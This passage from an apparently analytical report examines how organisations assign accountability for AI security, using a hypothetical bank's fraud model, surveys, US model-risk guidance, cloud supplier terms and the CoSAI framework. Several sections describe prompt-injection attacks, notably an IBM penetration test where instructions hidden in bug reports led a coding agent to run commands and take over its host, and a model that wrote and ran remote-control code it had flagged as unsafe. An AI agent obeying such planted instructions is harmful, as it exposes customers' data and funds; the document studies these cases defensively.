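None of the main answers in the table is a manager like the bank's head of card fraud, who is listed as the fraud model's owner in the bank's records. Check Point offered "decentralized business units" as an option, but it wasn't among the top three answers. The surveys asked about the whole organisation, and an executive accountable for all of its AI may have little to do with any one system. The bank could report a clear owner for AI security even if nobody there would notice that the fraud model was letting small supermarket payments through.

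Even when an organisation has decided who owns AI security, that decision may have little effect on daily work. In Check Point's survey, 45% of organisations had written policies on AI security, but only 14% actively enforced and audited them. Check Point, which sells products for applying one policy everywhere, attributes the gap to owners who lack the means to do so. Whatever the cause, a data scientist may be able to connect a new data source to the fraud model against written policy because nobody checks.

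### Does settling accountability lead to better controls?

Zeltser reports that organisations that had not established who was accountable were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to have no dedicated control for any AI asset. This is the most direct evidence in these surveys that unsettled accountability does harm, but it is weak.

Zeltser acknowledges that the group is small. It is one in eight of 300 people, or about 38. A ratio of two in a group that size is stronger or weaker evidence depending on how many organisations lacked controls, but Zeltser's summary gives only the ratio. The table shows two hypothetical cases, assuming that 135 respondents had an accountable CISO.

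| | No dedicated control, CISO accountable | No dedicated control, accountability not established | Ratio | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of controls is rare | 14 of 135 (10%) | 8 of 38 (21%) | 2.0 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| Lack of controls is common | 34 of 135 (25%) | 19 of 38 (50%) | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

In the first case, the two kinds of organisation might not differ at all. In the second, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

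Organisations with no dedicated control may also still have some protection. A dedicated control is one set up for a particular AI asset, such as a model or an agent's credentials. Zeltser and Yu found that organisations most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. The bank's spending caps on cards, separate accounts for programs and alarm on monthly fraud losses all limit an attack on the fraud model, but a respondent might not count any of them as dedicated to AI. The most common AI asset in the survey was AI-written code, which hardly any respondents named as their main worry. An organisation that had no other AI and checked this code with its usual tools could be counted as having no dedicated control without being in much danger.

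Suppose the difference is real. Something else could still cause both the missing controls and the missing owner, and the obvious candidate is inexperience with AI. Imagine that 24% of organisations new to AI have no dedicated control, compared with 4% of experienced ones, and that it makes no difference who is accountable. If newcomers make up 80% of the organisations with unsettled accountability but 30% of those with an accountable CISO, the shares without controls are:

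- Accountability not established: 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%
- CISO accountable: 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%

The first group is twice as likely to lack controls, although naming an accountable person would change nothing.

Company size is a less convincing explanation. In the IANS and Artico survey, the share of companies with no single accountable executive was about the same in every size group, and CISOs were accountable more often at small companies, which presumably have fewer specialised controls. However, the survey asked about governance, so the pattern for security may differ.

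Adopting controls could also lead an organisation to make someone accountable. A bank that decides to buy a filter for prompt injection, for example, has to work out who will pay for it and who will respond to its alerts. Or the link could reflect what respondents know, since an analyst who doesn't know who is accountable may not know what controls the organisation has either.

Zeltser cautiously suggests that many of the unsettled organisations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about how to secure AI, and that those that have decided are the ones with controls. On that view, indecision explains both gaps. Zeltser still advises organisations without an accountable person to start by choosing one, which is sensible because somebody has to make the other decisions. But the survey can't show how many controls they would then adopt.

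A second link between ownership and security comes from the smaller IANS and Artico survey of 113 CISOs, most of whose organisations had not tested their AI systems against attack. Lagonsin reports that CISOs' confidence about managing AI risk over the next 24 months was tied more closely to organisational readiness, including clear ownership of AI governance, than to security controls alone. Okoone's consultancy blog post *Better AI security today does not guarantee confidence about tomorrow* reports that ownership was clearly defined for 74% of optimistic CISOs and 40% of pessimistic ones.

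The survey doesn't show that readiness "Is What Builds Confidence in AI", as the title of an IANS press release (2026) states. Optimists also did better on leaders' understanding of AI risk (80% against 48%), control of the AI security budget (81% against 50%), full staffing (41% against 9%) and effective use of AI by the security team (70% against 38%). All five gaps are between 31 and 34 percentage points. Clear ownership may simply be one of many things that well-run organisations have, or optimistic CISOs may rate everything about their organisations more highly.

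Confidence is a poor measure of protection. In Proofpoint's survey of 1,600 CISOs, about 86% thought their controls gave adequate protection against the risks of AI, online software and modern ways of working, yet more than 75% feared that employees were using AI in ways that could expose sensitive company data.

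## Which arrangements make someone answer for a model's security?

The bank could name its head of card fraud as the fraud model's owner and change nothing else. Reco, which sells security software, says an owner needs visibility of the systems, authority over the people who use them, a budget, and some consequence for failure. This is a vendor's opinion, but it makes a useful check. The head of card fraud would be the owner in name only if they never saw the model's test results, couldn't delay a release, couldn't pay for monitoring and lost nothing when fraud doubled.

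The arrangements below give those four things to different people. No widely known study has compared losses from machine learning models at organisations that divide the work differently, which would be the best evidence for choosing among the arrangements. The survey by Zeltser and Yu comes closest, but the link it reports between unsettled accountability and missing controls is weak. Most of the remaining evidence comes from interviews, consultants' advice and studies of ordinary software teams.

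### The security team owns everything

Under this arrangement, the CISO's team sets the rules, tests each model, monitors it in use and approves every release. The team already has on-call staff and incident procedures, and nobody judges it on whether the model launches on time.

The main danger of designating security experts is that everyone else stops thinking about attacks. Mink and colleagues cite research on ordinary software in which developers came to treat security as the designated experts' problem. The same could easily happen at the bank, where data scientists choose the training data and features weeks before a security tester sees the model. If they ignore attackers at that stage, the tester may receive a finished model that relies on features a thief can easily change.

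When a security team runs everything, nobody else checks its work. In ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*, Vintz, whose company sells security products, describes an AI agent, set up by a security team, that mistakenly had access to financial models, strategy documents and internal messages. Thousands of employees could query it and retrieve information that wasn't meant for them. This is a single anecdote, but people in any department find it hard to spot their own configuration mistakes.

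### Data scientists own their models and security advises

In this arrangement, the head of data science answers for the fraud model's security from its first dataset to its retirement, and security staff offer advice and tools. The people who can change the model are therefore responsible for it. But they can also ignore the advice, and a team whose target is the everyday block rate has a reason to do so.

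Written assignments may help more than advice. Mink and colleagues cite studies in which software teams gradually put other tasks ahead of security work unless managers explicitly assigned it. A comment from one analyst they interviewed also suggests this: "I just follow the protocols." Someone who works like that would presumably run an attack test if the protocol included one.

Mink and colleagues therefore recommend a secure development lifecycle, a fixed set of security steps at each stage of building a model, with time set aside for them. They also suggest that organisations make it a policy to evaluate models with existing attack tools. They didn't test either recommendation, and their reasons for expecting the lifecycle to work come largely from software development.

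### Security specialists and advocates inside the data science team

A third option is to put someone who cares about security among the data scientists. That person may be a security engineer permanently assigned to their team, or a "champion", a data scientist who volunteers to promote security to colleagues. Mink and colleagues recommend champions because studies of software teams found that champions made developers more aware of security, got them talking to the security team and led them to adopt more protections. A survey of app developers also linked working with security experts to more frequent security updates, although fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to one.

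These results may not carry over fully to data science teams, for two reasons. First, many of the software developers already knew about common vulnerabilities and how to fix them, whereas most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had misunderstood at least one basic idea about attacks on models. A champion in a data science team would therefore have to start with more basic material. Second, software champions can often point to a repair that fixes the vulnerability, but a champion at the bank may be able to offer only a trade-off, such as a slightly lower block rate in return for a model that is harder to fool, and colleagues may reasonably refuse it.

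Mink and colleagues acknowledge that champions may also lack the expertise or resources to put defences in place. They recommend a specialist role in machine learning security as well. For organisations that can't afford one, they suggest finding the person on the security team who understands machine learning best and can handle simpler measures, such as removing sensitive records from training data.

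*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much more detail, among eight roles. At the bank, the head of card fraud would be the "business stakeholder", who sets security goals and policies. A solution architect would design the system and write the threat model. Data engineers would protect incoming data, and data scientists would train the model to resist attack. Software engineers would write secure code, and DevOps engineers would build security checks into the automated release process. An MLOps engineer would coordinate those four groups and run the live model. A SecMLOps engineer would assess the system's security, watch for attacks and lead the response to incidents.

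The scheme is a good checklist of necessary work. It is less helpful on accountability, because its summary table lists each role's duties and required knowledge but not who can stop a release. The table also seems to swap the knowledge required for two roles, so a bank that copied it into its job descriptions would train the wrong people. It lists robust training and attacks on models under data engineers and secure data ingestion under data scientists, while the accompanying text does the reverse.

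Zhang and colleagues tested technical defences on a system that detects pedestrians. With no attack, the defences raised its average miss rate from 9.9% to 11.4%. Under one common evasion attack, they lowered the miss rate from 35.6% to 14.9%. In some tests, the training defences alone did as well as the complete set or better. A single engineer could have installed all the defences, so these results don't show that eight roles work better than three.

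The paper accepts that eight roles are also too many for a small organisation to introduce at once. A small team that merges them may lose the separation of duties that helps people catch each other's mistakes. For example, the same engineer at a small bank might prepare the payments data, train the model and test it.

### A head of AI security

Most of the largest companies in the survey Hinton describes have a head of AI security, who usually does another job as well. This gives the data science and security teams one contact, who can keep the list of models, set the standard for testing them and argue for money when the CISO divides the security budget.

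One person can't examine every model closely. If the bank has 60 models and its head of AI security spends two days a year on each, that takes 120 working days. For a fraud model retrained every two weeks, those two days would have to cover 26 versions. The role therefore suits decisions such as which models need an attack test and what the test should contain, but other people have to run it.

A head of AI security who reports to the CISO may have no power over a model that belongs to the card business. In that case the post mainly improves the advice. It could even make things worse if data scientists leave security to that person, as software developers sometimes do with designated experts. The available surveys count these posts but don't measure how security changed after companies created them.

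### A cross-functional committee

A committee brings together knowledge that no single department has. A member from the credit department could tell the others that the department uses fraud scores to set card limits. The security team might otherwise learn this during an attack. Crowe's *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, advice from a consultancy, recommends a working group that reviews AI risks every quarter and has the authority to pause a deployment or restrict how staff use a system.

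The bank would produce about six new versions of the fraud model between quarterly meetings. The committee can't approve each one or respond to an attack at six in the morning. Crowe's advice to define interventions in advance partly solves this, if the committee also names someone who can carry them out between meetings.

A committee can also leave nobody answerable for a bad decision. CPO Magazine's *AI Risk Has an Ownership Problem* describes boards that ask who owns AI risk and find that "it's everyone, which means no one." If the committee approves a model that loses $250,000, every member can truthfully say that the others approved it too. A committee works better when it advises and sets rules for one owner, who makes the final decision alone.

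### Independent review by a second team

Banks have long had one team check another's models. Many organise this through the "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run a business activity and manage its risks, such as the head of card fraud and the data scientists. The second line, which at a bank usually includes a model risk team, sets standards and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third line, and they report to the board on whether the other two are doing their jobs.

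Security teams can belong to more than one line in this scheme. If the CISO's staff choose the query limits for the scoring interface, they are doing first-line work and shouldn't be the only people who judge whether the limits are adequate.

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main US guidance on checking banks' models for the next 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026), so any bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 is out of date.

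The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get people to change it where necessary. To do this they need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. A junior reviewer at the bank who discovers the supermarket problem but can't delay the release has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing.

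The agencies also advise banks to name the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life, and to watch for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. Validation, which checks that a model works as expected, should normally happen before the model is first used. Internal auditors should judge whether the whole process is rigorous instead of repeating the validation.

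The new guidance, SR 26-2, is less strict than the old, SR 11-7, about who validates a model. Under SR 11-7, regulators generally expected validators to have no part in developing or using the model. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the reviewer's position in the organisation. A small bank could therefore ask a data scientist from the credit department to review the fraud model. Ankura, a consultancy, suggests that banks with few staff may need outside validators or a clearer separation of duties.

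The guidance has limited force. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that faces only $10 million of attempted card fraud a year is probably smaller. They say they won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, though they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. However, Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, mainly to gather facts.

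Following the guidance wouldn't necessarily make a model secure, because it covers errors, unsuitable uses and poor performance but not attackers. One recommended check, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what happened. In the earlier poisoning example, the criminals' payments were labelled "genuine", so this check would have made the poisoned model look better than the old one. The guidance also excludes fixed rules from its definition of a model, so a validator could skip the rules the bank would fall back on if it switched the model off.

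A second review helps most when the reviewers make different mistakes from the builders. Suppose the data scientists miss 40% of serious weaknesses, and reviewers working alone would also miss 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the weaknesses get past both teams. If the reviewers reuse the data scientists' test set and labels, they may miss the same weaknesses, in which case close to 40% still get through. The bank's reviewers should therefore collect some payments themselves and ask investigators to label them from scratch. The review team should also include at least one person who knows how to attack a model.

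SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. In November the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for examiners, which is meant mainly for those systems and uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The framework sets no requirements for banks. In it, the OCC advises examiners to consider what a system could do if it failed, and warns that a simple agent with permission to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. By that standard, the bank's refund agent needs closer oversight than its letter summariser. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists arrangements that a bank may adopt, including accountable executives, an owner for each use, a complete inventory and approval at important stages.

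An opinion article in American Banker argues that agents make it harder to hold a named person accountable, since SR 11-7 dealt with individual models that each had an owner. This is a real problem when several agents pass work to one another. If a summariser copies a hidden instruction and a refund agent obeys it, each system's owner can say that theirs worked as designed.

### What gives an owner's decisions force

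An owner needs a point at which work cannot continue without their consent, and a release gate provides one. The bank can set its release software to reject any version of the fraud model that lacks an attack test, a record of where the new training data came from, or a current risk acceptance.

Holding a meeting for each of 26 versions a year is impractical, so the gate has to open automatically in ordinary cases. Suppose it opens whenever the block rate on a set of altered payments is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's. The rate could then fall by two points with each version, or 52 points in a year, without the gate closing. Comparing each new version with the last one the owner approved in person keeps these drops from adding up.

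The gate also needs an emergency route. If criminals are using a gap that costs the bank an extra $83,000 a month, each day's delay in releasing a better model costs about $2,800. The agencies accept in SR 26-2 that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete. They advise the bank to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

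ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, observes that after an AI failure boards ask who approved the system, who was overseeing it and why people missed the warning signs. A signed and dated risk acceptance records who approved it. The signature means little if the model would have run without it, so the gate can reject new versions once the risk acceptance expires. The bank can also limit the risk each manager may accept. For example, the head of card fraud might sign for a bad-case loss of up to $500,000, and the chief risk officer for anything larger.

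Shared logs let both teams investigate without waiting for each other. For each payment, the bank could record the time, the account that sent the query, the model version, the score, the decision and any later dispute. A security analyst could then see that one merchant has sent 4,000 queries, and a data scientist could see that the merchant's made-up payments have scores close to the blocking limit. Mink and colleagues recommend such light monitoring because it needn't reduce the model's accuracy. They warn that storing queries creates a privacy risk, so the bank should replace names and card numbers with codes.

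Data scientists also need a target that rewards security. Suppose they can choose between Model A, which blocks 90% of ordinary fraud but only 50% of the kind of payment an attacker exploits, and Model B, which blocks 89.9% of ordinary fraud and 70% of the exploited kind. The table uses the bank's earlier assumptions that an attack has a 20% chance of happening each year and affects a quarter of fraud for three months.

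| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fraud missed in a year | $1,000,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Extra loss if an attack happens | $250,000 | $124,375 |
| Expected extra loss in a year | $50,000 | $24,875 |
| Total expected loss | $1,050,000 | $1,034,875 |

A team with a target for the everyday block rate will choose A, while one with a target for total expected loss will choose B, which is better for the bank as long as the yearly chance of an attack is above about 8%. The security team should write, and keep changing, the test attacks behind these figures. Otherwise the data scientists may unintentionally build a model that resists only those attacks.

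### Dividing the duties at the bank

The next table lists one accountable person for each duty. The last column, which shows what that person can decide alone, is as important as the names.

| Duty | Accountable person | Who does the work | What the accountable person can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Head of data science | Data engineers trace sources and changes; fraud investigators recheck a sample of labels; security staff look for linked accounts | Reject a dataset |
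| Model testing | Head of model risk | Security testers, and data scientists who didn't build the version, attack it; the builders fix what they find | Hold back a release |
| Interface limits | CISO | Software engineers set up accounts and query limits; data scientists advise on how much each score reveals | Cut off a user or return less detail |
| Monitoring | Head of card fraud | MLOps engineers watch the scores, security analysts watch who sends queries, investigators watch losses | Set alarm levels and pay for staff |
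| Incident response | CISO | A security analyst, a data scientist and a fraud investigator, all on call | Suspend the model for up to 24 hours |
| Risk acceptance | Head of card fraud | Data scientists list weaknesses; security staff report on controls; the model risk team checks both | Keep, restrict or retire the model, within a set limit |

The head of card fraud also answers for the system as a whole. That department already bears fraud losses, and Reco's rule is that whoever owns a risk when no AI is involved should also own it when AI is. The rule works well here because card fraud existed long before the model did.

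Other banks could reasonably divide the duties differently. A small one might hire an outside validator in place of a head of model risk. However a bank divides them, the head of data science shouldn't be accountable for the final attack test, since a bad result would delay the data science team's own work. In the table, the head of card fraud both accepts the risk and sets the alarm levels, and could set them too high to make a past decision look good. Internal auditors should therefore check those levels.

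### When fraud losses jump overnight

Suppose an alarm goes off at 6 a.m. because cardholders reported $30,000 of fraud in the past 24 hours, when the bank normally loses about $2,700 a day. The joint incident plan might run as follows.

1. The fraud investigator on call confirms that the reports are real, then calls the security analyst and the data scientist. The investigator also switches on a rule, approved in advance, that holds repeated small purchases at similar shops.
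2. The security analyst looks for a break-in. The analyst checks that the model file matches the released version, that no account has sent unusual queries and that the payment software still blocks high scores.
3. The data scientist runs the night's frauds through the previous version of the model. If that version blocks them, the latest retraining is the likely cause, and going back to the old version may help. If both versions miss them, the thieves have probably found a gap that the two share.
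4. The CISO decides by 7 a.m. whether to suspend the model and use the fallback rules. If so, the security analyst tells the credit department to stop raising card limits on the basis of fraud scores.
5. The head of card fraud decides within 24 hours whether the model can return to use, and signs a new risk acceptance if the gap is still open.

The bank should work out the cost of suspending the model before it has to suspend it. If the fallback rules block 70% of ordinary fraud instead of 90%, the bank loses about $5,500 more each day. The attack adds $27,300 a day, so suspension saves money if the rules stop more than about a fifth of the new fraud. These figures leave out the genuine payments that cruder rules would block, which the data scientists can estimate from past records.

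Without such a plan, the investigator might just ask for retraining, and the security analyst might never hear about the losses. Rehearsing the plan would show the bank how long the steps take.

### One accountable executive or several owners?

The accounting firm Cherry Bekaert favours a strong chief AI officer who has the authority to say no, even if the company then adopts less AI. If a board has to gather four executives to find out which AI systems the company uses and what the risks are, it may lose confidence in the answers. Crowe wants "AI stewards" in each business unit to approve uses, enforce limits and own the results. Deloitte's position is between the two. It accepts that no single department can manage every risk but insists that shared responsibility shouldn't make accountability ambiguous.

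Local owners have better information and incentives than a chief AI officer. The head of card fraud knows the cost of a blocked payment, and benefits from the $9 million of fraud that the bank stops each year. A chief AI officer who is blamed for incidents but gets no credit for fraud prevented has a reason to say no too often, and can't know each of the 60 models they oversee well.

Separate owners struggle to manage risks that arise between their systems, such as the summariser passing a hidden instruction to the refund agent. Crowe proposes explicitly assigning the handoff when a risk crosses from one team to another, which works if someone has noticed the handoff. The bank needs an executive above both owners for cases where they disagree about who should pay for a control, or where neither has noticed that their systems are connected.

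The two sides are therefore partly recommending people for different jobs. The bank can have one executive who keeps the full inventory, reports to the board and settles disputes, and a separate owner who answers for each system. Problems start when both believe they have the final say over the same release, so the bank has to write down who does.

The survey evidence doesn't settle the dispute. *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) reports a survey by Fastly, the cloud company where Erwin is CISO. In the survey, 62% said that shared responsibility improves response times, but this is an opinion, not a measurement. Half of "AI-first" organisations lacked clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of the others. AI-first organisations were also more likely to say that their most recent incident involved direct exploitation of AI (44% against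 6%), and they took longer to recover (6.8 months against 3.9). Unclear accountability may have contributed, but organisations that use more AI also have more of it to attack, and this alone could explain much of the difference between 44% and 6%.

### CISOs and the systems they can't stop

Many CISOs complain that they will take the blame for AI systems that other people chose and control. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' view that a CISO's authority must match their accountability. Fastly's survey gives the complaint some support. The CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach at 73% of organisations, but IT operations staff took part in managing incidents at 69% and cybersecurity teams at 64%. Respondents split evenly on whether ownership was clear, with 43% on each side. Far fewer CISOs were accountable for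 AI governance in the survey that Hinton describes, although the two surveys differed in their questions and respondents.

Erwin reports that 94% of organisations were changing their policies on CISO liability. Some were involving the board more or defining roles more clearly, while others concentrated on legal protection. Erwin, who has a personal stake in the issue, argues that legal protection is useful but doesn't fix a vulnerable system. After an incident, a board should ask whether the CISO had the means to deal with the risk, and who accepted the risk if the organisation delayed action.

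An organisation can match authority to accountability by giving the CISO power to stop a system, or by holding the person who already has that power accountable. An unlimited veto would bias the CISO towards refusal, as it would a chief AI officer, because the CISO gains little from a model that works well. The bank's 24-hour limit on suspensions reduces that problem. A mistaken one-day suspension costs about $5,500 in extra fraud and inconveniences customers, while an attack that costs $83,000 a month and runs unnoticed for a year costs about $1 million. Counting only fraud, about 180 mistaken suspensions would cost as much as one such attack.

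The CISO still answers for some risks after accountability moves to the business owner. Erwin accepts that CISOs must answer for the decisions and risks within their remit, and at the bank that includes the interface limits. If the partner merchant copies the model because nobody limited its queries, the CISO is accountable, because the head of card fraud accepted only the risk from split supermarket purchases.

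## How do laws and supplier contracts divide responsibility?

The bank built its fraud model, so it can assign every security duty for that model to its own staff. It can't do that for the language model that summarises dispute letters or the agent that issues refunds if it rents both from a cloud company, because nobody at the bank trained these models or can repair them. The supplier's terms determine which duties fall on the bank, and the bank then has to decide who on its staff will carry them out.

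### What cloud companies agree to secure

Cloud companies call the split "shared responsibility". The provider secures the buildings, hardware and network, and the customer secures whatever it puts on them. The customer's share depends on what it buys. If the bank buys a finished letter summariser, the supplier is responsible for almost everything except the bank's data and its staff's behaviour. If the bank rents access to a model and builds its own summariser, it has to secure that application too. If it rents bare computers and installs a downloaded model, it also has to secure the model.

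Microsoft generally assigns AI security duties to whoever performs the task. It advises customers to start with finished applications, which require the least expertise, and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and security. This advice is reasonable for a bank with no language model specialists, although Microsoft also sells finished applications.

Documents from three other suppliers show how they divide responsibility in practice. AWS's *Prompt injection security* covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and its *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* covers what happens after an attack. Google Cloud publishes a similar division of responsibility for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, are contract terms rather than guidance.

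| Duty | AWS | Google Cloud | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the data centres and the service | AWS | Google | Outside these terms |
| Decide who and what has access | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Prevent prompt injection | Customer, explicitly | Not mentioned, but the customer secures its own applications | Not mentioned, but the customer answers for what agents do |
| Handle incidents | AWS for the service itself, the customer for its own side | Google for the platform; the customer monitors its applications and reports to Google as necessary | The customer monitors accounts that agents pay from and raises errors with the payment provider |

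Google's page leaves the most room for argument about who is responsible. If a Google model follows an instruction hidden in a dispute letter, the bank could blame the platform and Google could blame the bank's application. A longer paper from Google Cloud (2025) goes through individual security controls and separates the protections Google builds in from those the customer should consider adding. The bank has to read both documents to learn its responsibilities.

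### Prompt injection and an agent's permissions

AWS justifies its position by comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. Amazon supplies a secure database, and customers have to write applications that don't let strangers send it commands. David C argued that this comparison is misleading because a language model doesn't keep commands and data apart. AWS's list of good practices includes parameterised queries and the removal of special characters. These protect a database behind the model, but they won't stop an instruction written in plain English in a customer's letter.

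The customer is therefore responsible for a weakness in a model that it can't change. There is still a case for this, because only the bank knows that its agent should never refund more than $500 a day, and only the bank can build that limit into its payment software. AWS offers a better argument on its security blog than its comparison with databases. It argues that a model can be told to respect limits but "has no reliable mechanism to enforce them", so fixed controls outside the agent should govern which tools it can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. Elsewhere on the blog, AWS recommends giving each agent the fewest permissions it needs and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences.

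AWS also offers a filter for prompt attacks and a preliminary check on what users type, but the customer has to switch them on. Adaptive attackers have beaten many filters of this kind, so a bank that switches on everything must still accept some risk.

A customer's duties can also grow without notice. In June 2026 the analyst firm Securosis complained that AWS had introduced a data retention setting with no warning. Anyone with the right key could run one command that would let Anthropic keep an account's prompts and outputs for 30 days when the account used certain Anthropic models. Securosis accepted that the customer was responsible for managing the setting, but objected that somebody could change it before the customer's security team knew it existed.

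OpenAI's terms address agents most directly. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and is responsible for its actions, the content it shares and any payments. The customer must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI's indemnity covers a customer's liability for claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. So if the bank's refund agent ran on OpenAI's service and followed a hidden instruction to pay out $5,000, nothing in the service terms would make OpenAI cover the loss.

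SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), by the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case, argues that dividing security tasks is not enough once AI takes actions. Customers and suppliers also need to agree on what an agent may do, who can halt it, who keeps proof of its actions and who bears the cost of a mistake. For the refund agent, the bank sets the permissions, can switch the agent off and bears the loss. Proof is harder because the bank's records show only that the agent paid $5,000. A record of what the model read and did is needed to tell whether it followed a hidden instruction or simply misjudged. If the supplier holds that record, the bank needs a contractual right to see it, agreed before any incident.

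### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has tried to close these gaps with its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Under the framework, every component in these layers should have exactly one accountable party.

In CoSAI's main example, a prompt injection causes a chatbot to reveal customers' personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model's developer accountable for how easily prompts can manipulate the model and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate, which limits the damage. The application's developer is accountable for checking inputs and for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation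 that deployed the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having an incident plan.

This is more useful than asking whose fault the leak was, because each party can see which repair it is responsible for. If the bank built the chatbot itself, it would fill two of the four roles and would still have to divide those duties between the application's developers and the data's owner.

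CoSAI breaks its own rule of naming one accountable party in the hardest cases, where a bank most needs one. When an application runs on a rented platform, CoSAI marks accountability for the documents it retrieves as "shared". For the most autonomous agents, the supplier of the agent platform shares accountability with the application's developer.

The framework also conflicts with suppliers' terms. CoSAI makes the provider of a rented agent platform responsible for the prompts that an agent uses to plan its work and call its tools, while AWS makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. In a dispute, only the contract would count. CoSAI accepts that the framework sets no consequences for failure, and tells organisations to put remedies in their contracts. Banks should also check the framework's references, because the May 2026 text still relies on SR 11-7, the US model-risk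 guidance that regulators replaced in April.

The framework's most practical advice is about what evidence to request. CoSAI suggests asking a model's maker for its red-team results and training data documentation, and an agent's supplier for documents explaining how a person can override the agent. For agents that act largely on their own, it calls for testing the off switch every month or after each deployment. A bank can put these requests in a contract without adopting the rest of the framework.

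Outsiders may hold a company responsible regardless of how it and its suppliers have divided the work. CoSAI cites the case of an airline that refused to honour what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and made it pay $812.02.

### Two agents that broke under test

In 2025, IBM researchers attacked two unnamed commercial agent products with permission. Their paper, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), describes what happened when developers assumed that somebody else had dealt with security.

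One product used an agent to help programmers fix bugs. When someone reported a bug on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, the owner of the code could add a tag to make the agent investigate. The testers wrote reports with instructions hidden in the formatting. The owner saw an ordinary bug report, but the agent read the full text and followed the instructions.

The developers had limited the agent to a list of approved commands and banned some dangerous options. But two approved commands, normally used to edit text and find files, had lesser-known features that could run other programs. The testers used these features to take control of the computer running the agent, from which they could reach stored copies of other customers' code. The attack required no access beyond the ability to report a bug.

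The other product let customers design their own agents and ran any code they supplied. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the language model identified the code as possibly unsafe but still wrote and ran it. Data also remained on the server between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

Eykholt and colleagues asked both development teams what protection they had relied on. The bug-fixing team said that a user who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Developers had also trusted the company's existing cloud security, which had worked for ordinary applications. Its monitoring didn't flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. The design platform's team had expected customers to add safeguards before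 putting their agents to serious use.

These answers resemble what data scientists told earlier researchers, except that the developers had handed the work to users and infrastructure staff. Users can't meaningfully consent to an instruction the screen doesn't show. If an investigator at the bank clicked "approve" on a refund after reading a letter with hidden text, the bank would have a record of human approval but very little protection.

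Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are. The testers also had the source code, although they think a determined attacker could have worked out much the same from outside. They also examined the February 2026 version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. It had many more defences, including isolated environments for some of its tools. But its main session ran outside that isolation by default, and its permission rules had become so complex that users could easily weaken them by mistake. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that typical developers and users no longer have the expertise to secure agents themselves, and want researchers to supply ready-made protections.

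### What 272 experts thought

Suppliers' terms put much of the responsibility on customers, but most experts in a 2025 study placed it on other parties. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. It covered 24 risks and had 272 participants, 103 of whom claimed expertise in the security of AI systems.

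For nearly all the risks, the experts gave the companies that develop general-purpose models a median responsibility of 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about the same. Users and people affected by AI decisions mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable. The main argument for holding developers responsible was that their design choices affect everyone who later uses the model, so fixing problems at that stage does the most good.

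One participant firmly rejected this view for security. This expert wrote that the weakness lies in the whole system rather than in the model, so the organisation that deploys the system has to manage that weakness. No one expects a system to secure itself, and customers already struggle to hold the makers of ordinary software responsible for flaws. A developer that also hosts its model would count as a deployer for this purpose.

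Another participant made a technical point that partly supports the dissent. A model processes an administrator's instructions and a user's text in the same way, so protection has to come from safeguards outside the model, and these sometimes fail. Deployers are usually in the best position to add such safeguards. But they can't make the model itself harder to trick, and every customer of an easily tricked model has to build the same defences, so there is a good case for holding the developer responsible for that weakness.

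The study can't settle the question. Its responsibility score combines who ought to act, who can act and who causes the harm, and a cloud customer might score very differently on each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data wouldn't resolve it. The majority view also barely applies to the fraud model, which has no general-purpose developer. And the study counts a whole bank as one "deployer", so it can't help resolve a dispute between a CISO and a head of data science who each think the other is responsible.

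### The EU AI Act

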